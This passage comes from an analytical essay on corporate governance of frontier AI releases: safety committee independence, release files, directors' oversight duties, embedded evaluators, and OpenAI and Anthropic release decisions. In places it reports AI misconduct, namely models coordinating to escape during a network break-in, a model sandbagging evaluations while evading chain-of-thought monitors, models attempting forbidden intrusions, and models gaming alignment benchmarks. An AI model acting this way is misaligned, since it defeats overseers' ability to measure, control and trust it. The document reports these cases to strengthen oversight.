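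Excluding employees does not remove every conflict. A customer may be as eager for a new model's release as its developer, and an investor loses money if a delay sends buyers to a competitor. The California memorandum requires a majority of the operating company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the operating company's board decides whether a director meets the second condition. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website.

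Barring all of the developer's customers would exclude the heads of most large companies. That would be a serious drawback for a full board, but it seems reasonable for a committee of three to five people. The committee could require that its members have no job, shares or significant business with the developer or its rivals. An outside lawyer could apply the test so that directors do not have to judge their colleagues.

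Technical expertise protects against a different failure, in which independent members approve a model because they cannot see the flaws in the evidence. Suppose the safety team reports that a model failed in all 100 attempts to break into a test network. A lawyer or a general might accept the result as it stands, but a specialist would ask how long each attempt lasted, which tools the model had, and whether it might have recognised the test and held back.

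Expertise outside AI research also matters, because a committee made up only of researchers could understand the tests perfectly and still miss a legal or security problem. Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel, may be better placed than a machine learning professor to notice that management has quietly redefined a threshold. Nakasone's experience is useful for judging whether a foreign government could steal a model.

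One specialist is too few because the other members will tend to defer to that person on technical questions, so a committee of four in effect has one voter on the questions that matter most. With Christiano, the SSC has two specialists who can disagree, and the other members can learn from their disagreements.

### Numbers and hours

A committee needs enough members to keep working when one is ill or has a conflict, but few enough that each feels responsible. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the members must attend, and a majority of those present decides. A committee of two can therefore act only if both attend and agree. Three to five members is better, preferably an odd number, although a recusal can still produce a tie. The SSC had four members from September 2024, and Christiano's arrival made it five if nobody had left.

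How much time members have may matter more than how many members there are. Members who are short of time will probably read the summary and approve what it recommends. If a serious review takes three working days and the company brings the committee ten models or major changes a year, each member needs six working weeks for reviews alone. All SSC members serve part-time, Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano has his government post. A company should agree on the hours with a candidate before appointing them, and should turn down even an impressive candidate who does not have the time.

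### Staff, advisers and pay

A committee without its own staff depends on analysis by the people it oversees. Two or three analysts of its own could read the full test results, check whether management had kept earlier promises, and point out the sections the committee should debate. When the 2025 agreements came out, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff.

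Under the agreements, the operating company must provide the foundation with the services, technology and employees it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The operating company cannot end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent. In September 2026, however, an update from Not For Private Gain that Calvin co-signed found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants.

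Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the operating company "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant that the foundation leaves oversight to the company. But oversight also needs staff. Employees borrowed from the company would help, but they would eventually return to managers whose work they had criticised. At least some of the analysts should therefore work only for the foundation.

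A committee that can hire outside advisers can get help with questions its own staff cannot answer. In 2024 OpenAI arranged for two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to support the SSC's work. Joyce was already advising the company on security. When the company hires advisers, it also decides whether to renew their contracts, however good they are, so a committee should be able to choose and dismiss its own. The California memorandum lets the attorney general hire experts at the foundation's expense to review certain major transactions, but it does not give the SSC a similar right. The committee's unpublished mandate may do so.

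Pay can bias even carefully chosen members. A member who receives shares or options gains from a successful launch and may lose from a delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. That authority is more likely to survive if the members' own wealth does not depend on revenue. The safest arrangement would be a fixed fee that is large enough to compensate members for their hours and does not depend on whether a model is released. The memorandum sets no rule on the pay or shareholdings of SSC members.

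At OpenAI, a fixed fee would not remove all the financial pressure, because the foundation owns a large part of the company. After the restructuring, its stake was about 26% and worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026 it was worth close to $200 billion. If delaying a release lowers OpenAI's value, the foundation has less to spend on curing diseases. Even under the rule that only the mission counts on safety questions, a determined director could argue that the foundation's grants are part of the mission.

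### Anthropic's committee of two

According to The Standard, Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Two is the fewest members it could have without leaving everything to one person. Neither member is an Anthropic executive, so the committee avoids the main problem with OpenAI's first safety committee.

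Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. Drug companies routinely spend years on a product, then either wait for a regulator to accept the evidence or abandon the product. That experience could be valuable when management is impatient to release a model. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they depend on others to tell them whether the tests were any good. Narasimhan also runs a very large company.

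The Standard's account of the prospectus names the committee's members but does not describe a charter or any powers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reserves its one approval role for the full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so any power the committee has to stop a release by itself would have to come from its charter or another board decision. Investors should ask to see the text of that charter or decision before treating the committee as equivalent to the SSC.

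Anthropic's management also takes part in nominations, through its president, Daniela Amodei, who sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq rules allow this because the Trust elects most of the directors, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" that does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Nominating committees commonly recommend who should serve on a board's other committees, so she may be helping to choose the people who oversee her own work. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to have only independent directors on its operating company's nominating committee.

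The Trust's power over a majority of the seats limits management's influence, but it does not guarantee expertise. The commentator thezvi regards the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If he is right, neither the Trust nor the committee it helps fill is well able to challenge Anthropic's researchers on technical grounds. Adding one independent AI safety researcher would address this and give the committee a third vote.

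### Committees with other jobs

In 2025, Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee and Meta's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee oversaw major risks as well as the accounts, while Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversaw responsible AI.

In some respects an audit committee is a better model than the SSC. American rules require a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors and to have the authority to hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. But its members have to understand financial statements, not AI evaluations, and the accounts already fill their meetings. A policy committee is more likely to have discussed AI, but usually in terms of principles and reputation. Neither is well suited to deciding within a few days whether to release a model. Signatories of the White House accord could meet its call for a board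 committee by adding a line to an existing committee's charter. Companies that do so should at least give that committee the same right to hire advisers and add a member who understands AI evaluations.

### Serving on both boards

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement object most to its overlapping boards. Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the operating company's board. Someone on both boards might approve a launch plan as a company director and then have to stop it as a member of the SSC. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

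One reply is that only directors can exercise a board's powers. A committee of outside experts can advise a company, but the board cannot give them its authority to halt a release. This is also why employees could sit on the SSC in May 2024, when it only made recommendations.

The reply correctly explains why the SSC's members must be directors of the foundation, but not why they should also be directors of the operating company. The examples of Kolter and Christiano show that they need not be. At a company with a single board, such as Anthropic, some overlap is unavoidable, so critics should look instead at whether executives sit on the committee or choose its members.

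A more practical argument for overlap is that directors of the operating company learn about its plans early, and they can help dismiss a chief executive who ignores them. Observer seats provide most of the same information without adding a duty of loyalty to the company. A director's influence is harder to replace, although the foundation's board can remove the company's directors if necessary.

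Evidence since 2025 weakens Weissman's criticism but does not settle it. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. That record is better than never having requested anything, but because management accepted both requests, it does not show what would happen if management refused one.

OpenAI's main remedies for divided loyalty are training and a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties, taught by outside lawyers and the operating company's own chief compliance officer. The course may remind them of the rules, but it is unlikely to change how they see a launch they have already supported. Christiano's appointment gave the foundation the second separate director it had promised to add by late October 2026. Because he was new to the board, nobody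 had to leave the operating company's board.

If the SSC's other members have not changed, three of its five members still serve on both boards. Kolter and Christiano, who do not, would need at least one of those three votes for a majority to stop a release. If one of the three exchanged their seat on the operating company's board for an observer seat, directors who do not serve on both boards would have a majority on the committee.

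Even then, the foundation's board would control the committee's membership, and most of that board, including Altman, also serves on the operating company's board. The agreements made Kolter chair when the restructuring took effect but do not guarantee that he will remain chair. The foundation's board could replace him and Christiano with more compliant directors without changing the committee's formal authority, provided the new chair did not sit on the operating company's board. Fixed committee terms, with removal only for serious misconduct, would make that much harder.

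## What the board needs to know before it decides

Even an expert, independent committee can judge only the evidence it receives. Before OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, its directors found out late about two releases, one through social media and the other through an employee.

### ChatGPT and the test in India

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the launch, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of it on Twitter, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that he was disappointed she kept revisiting such issues, and he pointed to a law firm's finding that concerns about product safety did not drive Altman's removal. His reply did not answer her claim about the launch, but Altman disputed her recollection.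 He said the company had talked with the board about its release plans and had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key preview of a model that customers could already use.

Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI mostly supports Toner. In May 2026 she testified that directors routinely lacked information about major developments, including the ChatGPT launch, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She was not surprised that the board hadn't been told, because she was used to it being poorly informed, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had not told the board of the decision to launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis, a third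 former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release that happened without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers also used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. But three directors gave much the same account, and Altman's version may be compatible with theirs. The board could have discussed a general plan without hearing that a particular product was about to launch. If management really saw ChatGPT as minor, a rule requiring notice of "major" releases would not have helped. A board should decide for itself which releases require notice, for example any new product open to the public.

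The test in India bypassed the joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created for such cases. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and the joint board reviewed any model that reached one before its first release or its use in a further product. The review included a search for unidentified capabilities. Microsoft said the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4. The joint board depended on both companies to submit their models and wait for an answer, and it was not a committee of either company's directors.

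In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing, without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew about it, but management did not tell the directors. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee told one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned the test. Windows Central also reported Altman's silence, and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

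Microsoft told The New York Times in June 2024 that the tests had not used OpenAI's models. It later acknowledged that they had included an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had approved the tests only afterwards. At the trial, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that the test came before the joint board's review, according to TechCrunch.

According to AI Directory, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati said in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had exempted a new model from the Deployment Safety Board's review. A committee can guard against such disputes by requiring every exemption in writing, signed by the lawyer who granted it.

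### The file for a release

A committee should receive one file for each release decision, with the seven parts in the table below. The suggested deadlines are in working days before the vote, and assume that members need three days to read the file and that staff need about a week to repeat a doubtful test.

| Part of the file | Who prepares it | Latest useful arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results against each threshold | Testing team | 10 days |
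| Tests of safeguards | Testers who did not build the safeguards | 10 days |
| Incidents in training and internal use | Security and research staff | 10 days, then updates until the vote |
| What nobody tested | Testing team, checked by the committee's own analysts | 10 days |
| Outside evaluators' findings | The evaluators | 5 days, with early warning of anything serious |
| Dissent by staff | The staff who disagree | 5 days, or later if the evidence is new |
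| Conditions for withdrawal | Management | 5 days |

The capability results should show how close the model came to each threshold and which version the staff tested. A model can change between an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) and the version that customers get. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. If the tests covered only a checkpoint, the committee needs to know what changed afterwards.

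A single score may also not show how much it depends on the evaluators' judgment. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on the evaluators' methods. In such cases the file should give the range of results under different reasonable methods and briefly explain why they differ.

Safeguard tests should report how long the attackers tried, what tools they had and which safeguards they got past. They should also test the model in the way people will use it. Many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A model that refuses a dangerous question in a chat may still take a dangerous step when working as an agent.

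The incident list matters most for the decisions that precede a launch. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Not For Private Gain lists the choices OpenAI's employees had made: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they discovered models coordinating to escape, and how quickly to resume after a partial fix. A file with only test scores would have omitted these choices. The committee should also see near misses and whether each fix is complete.

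Staff who disagree with a release should write their own objections, because a manager's summary tends to soften them. A short account from the engineer who ran a test can be more useful than a long report on the discussion that followed.

Management may find it hardest to write down what nobody tested, whether because time ran out or because no good test exists. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A high score should go into the file with that caveat, or the directors will read it as reassurance.

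The withdrawal conditions should name the events that would make the company pull the model, the person who would do it, and how long it would take. For example, a condition could say that the security chief will switch off a feature within a day if outsiders use it to break into a network. "We will monitor for misuse" is too vague to act on. If the company plans to publish the weights, it won't be able to withdraw the model, so this part will be empty and the committee should demand stronger evidence in the others.

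Review becomes a formality once it is too late to act on the findings, which can happen before the launch date if, for instance, management has already promised the model to customers. Outside reviews are especially likely to arrive late. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, 2026, five weeks after the model's release. The version of the report it reviewed was dated February 11, also after the release. Such a review can help a board decide whether to keep selling a model, but it cannot inform the launch unless directors receive the findings privately beforehand. The file for an internal deployment can be shorter, but the board needs it before staff give the model access to company systems.

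### The duty of oversight

Directors who never ask for such information may breach a fiduciary duty. The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery said directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for informing them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. Either is a breach of the duty of loyalty, so the company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages, though it can for carelessness.

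For many years, courts dismissed almost every claim of this kind at the first hearing. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. Listeria in its products killed three people in 2015. The shareholder who sued alleged that managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court did not think this was enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it themselves.

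Boeing shareholders sued after two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. Management sent the board some safety information, but at its own discretion. In 2021 the Court of Chancery held that this did not amount to board-level monitoring and let the main claim proceed. OpenAI's directors in 2022 also seem to have heard what management chose to tell them, although OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit with no shareholders who could bring such a suit.

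These cases suggest that a frontier developer's board needs a committee responsible for model safety, a regular time to discuss it, a written rule on what management must report, and minutes showing that directors followed up on warnings. These measures do not guarantee good decisions, since the duty concerns directors' effort rather than results.

That is also why liability is rare. Shareholders have to show bad faith, and a board can usually defeat the claim even if its reporting system was mediocre and it used the system badly. Most suits fail before the shareholders get to question a witness. The directors of Blue Bell and Boeing both settled, Boeing's for $237.5 million paid by insurers, so neither case produced a finding of liability.

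The duty of oversight probably does not cover a release that is dangerous but legal. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to attack its customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022. The shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds itself broke the law, and the judge noted that successful oversight claims had typically involved illegal conduct. He left open whether failing to oversee a business risk could ever be enough for a claim. California's SB 53 may bring more failures within the duty, because a developer that ignores its official safety framework now breaks the law.

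A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. They must report serious warnings to their superiors or the board. An officer in charge of safety who sees an alarming test result should report it without waiting for a director to ask.

### Why the second channel must be independent

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of candidate models have a disqualifying flaw and that management's report catches 70% of these. Of every 1,000 candidates, 50 are flawed. The report catches 35, and the other 15, or 1.5% of all candidates, pass undetected. An independent second channel that catches half of the remaining flaws lowers this to 0.75%. If the second channel only repeats management's data, it catches none of them. The rate stays at 1.5%, but the committee will probably be overconfident because it has two reports that agree.

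If *p* is the share of candidates with a flaw, *a* the share of flaws the first channel catches, and *b* the share of the missed flaws that the second channel catches, then the share of candidates that pass with an undetected flaw is *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The value of *b* can be much lower than the second channel's overall success rate. Suppose a second team catches 25 of the 50 flawed models, but management had already caught 22 of those. The team adds only three, and 1.2% of candidates still pass with a flaw. A committee choosing a second channel should therefore ask what that channel could find that management would miss.

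A second channel also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 4% of the 950 sound models, the company delays 38 sound releases to stop seven or eight flawed ones. Those delays are worthwhile if a flaw could cause a catastrophe and each delay lasts a week, but not if the flaws are minor.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can serve as a second channel. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists validating safety claims and protecting against blind spots as reasons to use them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports provide examples of both. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. A reviewer can use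 management's own data to find faulty reasoning, but needs other sources to find facts that management left out.

METR investigated more deeply for its next assessment, studying internal data and interviewing staff over about eleven weeks from mid-August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. Directors need a second opinion on whether a model has crossed such a threshold, because management has an interest in concluding that it hasn't.

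METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers of the published version cannot check most of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but not from the company's own directors. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their role, so a committee can insist on the unredacted version. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano would have to rely on their observer rights and the foundation's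 contract with the company.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish,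 so these terms may reflect hard bargaining.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out holding equity in the company. A committee should ask how Accenture's other business with Anthropic fits that requirement.

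OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. The projects are useful and the partners are credible. OpenAI is not allowed to demand redactions from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. That is an improvement on June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

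But thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. They are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is probably what the company's Safety and Security Committee most needs to know. A second project with Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

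Evaluators also depend on employees who will speak frankly. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were afraid to talk, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

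CNBC found that it was still unclear in October whom embedded evaluators would report to. Apollo and METR will publish their findings, while Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. None of the agreements is known to give evaluators a way to report directly to the board. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

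The safety committee could fill that role. It could choose at least one evaluator itself, add its own questions to the evaluation, receive the full findings on the same day as management, and meet the evaluators without executives present. Members should ask to see the evidence as well as the conclusions. Cotra warns that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, so two competent evaluators could study the same model and disagree about whether it is safe to release.

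## How release decisions have been taken and recorded

After reading the file on a new model, a safety committee can do more than approve or reject its release. The exact wording of its decision matters because staff will work from it for months, but outsiders rarely see that wording. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have announced several delays and restrictions since 2024, usually through an executive, and it is often hard to tell what their directors did.

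### Six possible decisions

In a hypothetical case, a committee is deciding whether to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Testers got past its safeguards in one attempt out of ten. The committee could accept the risk and approve the release without conditions, or it could require the company to monitor all long tasks and report any break-in to the committee within a day. Each condition needs a named person to carry it out and a consequence if that person doesn't. Otherwise management can easily let it lapse once the model is on sale.

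Restricting access makes sense when the danger depends mainly on who uses the model. The committee could let banks and software makers use the model to repair their own systems before anyone else gets access. This does little to reduce the risk from the company's own use of the model.

A delay should end with a specific test, such as testers getting past the safeguards in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. This gives engineers a target and stops management from declaring the problem solved too early. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed", in the company's 2024 wording, quoted by Peters in The Verge, but someone still has to decide when the concerns have been addressed.

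If the committee refuses a release, staff could still use the model or build its successor with it, so the committee should decide in the same vote whether to allow either.

A model usually has to be withdrawn faster than a committee can meet. If the release file already lists who can switch the model off, the committee can meet within the next few days to decide whether it stays off.

With more than two options, the order of voting can change the result. Suppose two of five members want general release, two want restricted access and one wants to refuse release. If the model is released to everyone unless a majority agrees on a specific restriction, general release could go ahead even though three of the five oppose it. The chair can prevent this by first holding a vote on whether to block general release. Once that motion passes, the model stays unreleased while the committee chooses between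 restricted access and refusal.

### A usable record

A new member or a regulator should be able to tell from the record what the committee decided and whether the company complied. The record for the invented model could look like this.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May management offer the model to all paying customers from March 3? |
| Evidence | Tests of the final version, finished February 12; outside review received February 22; no tests of tasks longer than a day |
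| Vote | General release: two for, three against. Access for 40 approved companies: four for, one against |
| Dissent | One member would refuse, because nobody has tested the model on longer tasks |
| Conditions | The head of security approves each customer and reports any misuse to the committee within a day |
| Review | April 30; access ends on May 14 unless the committee renews it |

Writing down the question keeps an approval for 40 companies from being treated as approval for 4,000. Recording the dissent helps if something goes wrong during a long task, because the committee can then review why the majority was not worried. The expiry date makes inaction safe, because access ends if nobody acts. Members should agree on the text before the launch, because people tend to remember having had more doubts than they did about a decision that turned out badly.

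Shareholders of a Delaware company can inspect its minutes if they have a proper purpose, and often do so before suing directors. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the minutes bland. A reasonable compromise is to record the evidence and reasons in full but leave out who said what, unless a dissenter wants to be named.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the model was safe to release. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

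If the Post's account is right, OpenAI was planning its launch celebration while the evidence on GPT-4o's safety was still coming in, though this does not show that the model was unsafe. Such a short test period would also have left directors very little time to overturn management's decision. OpenAI formed the SSC two weeks after the launch.

### Anthropic's restrictions and delays

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the general public because of its cyber capabilities. An unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company. A committee that approves restricted access therefore needs evidence about the access controls as well as the model.

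Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. A delay is more convincing when the company gives something up for it, but this estimate is management's own and came months after the decision.

Anthropic also suspended Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and a later version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. A decision to resume a release needs a fuller record than the decision to suspend it, because by then customers are impatient and people are less alarmed about the original problem.

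On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a further delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that AI developers needed to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, though he still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

Anthropic announced two separate decisions. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company held back launches because safeguards against misuse were not strong enough.

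Anthropic delayed training for different reasons. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

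Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the pause because they never saw the original training date and cannot see when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, which makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay at least five weeks before Amodei publicized it.

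Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, so some funds had to buy them. The rise therefore does not show that investors reward caution or would react similarly to another delay.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what counts as safety research, and sees no sign that anyone checks whether it waits the 14 days. Directors could fix this with little effort by requiring a log of every job that uses the new model and asking the embedded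 evaluators from METR to inspect a sample.

Nolan and Scripps News attribute these decisions to Amodei or the company and do not mention a board vote. Anthropic's policy would not normally require one.

### OpenAI's pause and two Astra decisions

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next flagship, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its alignment standards. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the most important one on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments when it described the pause in *Path to Astra*.

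This is a fairly good public account of a pause because it includes what OpenAI had to fix before resuming. But it does not say who decided that OpenAI had met the requirements, or mention the board or the SSC. The SSC's authority over training is uncertain, so management may well have decided alone.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* that some cybersecurity customers got it first, with other paying customers to follow, while users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities. In the terms used above, this was approval with conditions and restricted access.

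OpenAI's evidence for the decision was mostly reassuring. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with normal safeguards off, Sol tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Other safeguards may catch many of the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, but a careful director would ask how many get past all of them.

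However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, better than Sol can. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading this text. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. This should worry a committee, which relies on evaluations to learn what a model can do. OpenAI said that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

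The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, said OpenAI's disclosure was unusually good. But it noted that OpenAI defined the Critical level and assessed its own model against it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a competitor's model has reached the same point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also uneven, with about 28 pages on monitoring the model's reasoning and less than a page on internal deployment.

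President Greg Brockman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the launch to reporters. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions the SSC. The committee can halt a release, so it presumably approved Astra or at least let it go ahead. But these documents do not show whether its members voted, set any of the restrictions, or discussed the monitoring problem.

On September 28, a day before its developers' conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model had not met the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns, which involved unauthorised behaviour by the model. The decision is more convincing because the timing was awkward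 for the company. It suggests that safety staff could change management's plans, whether or not any director was involved.

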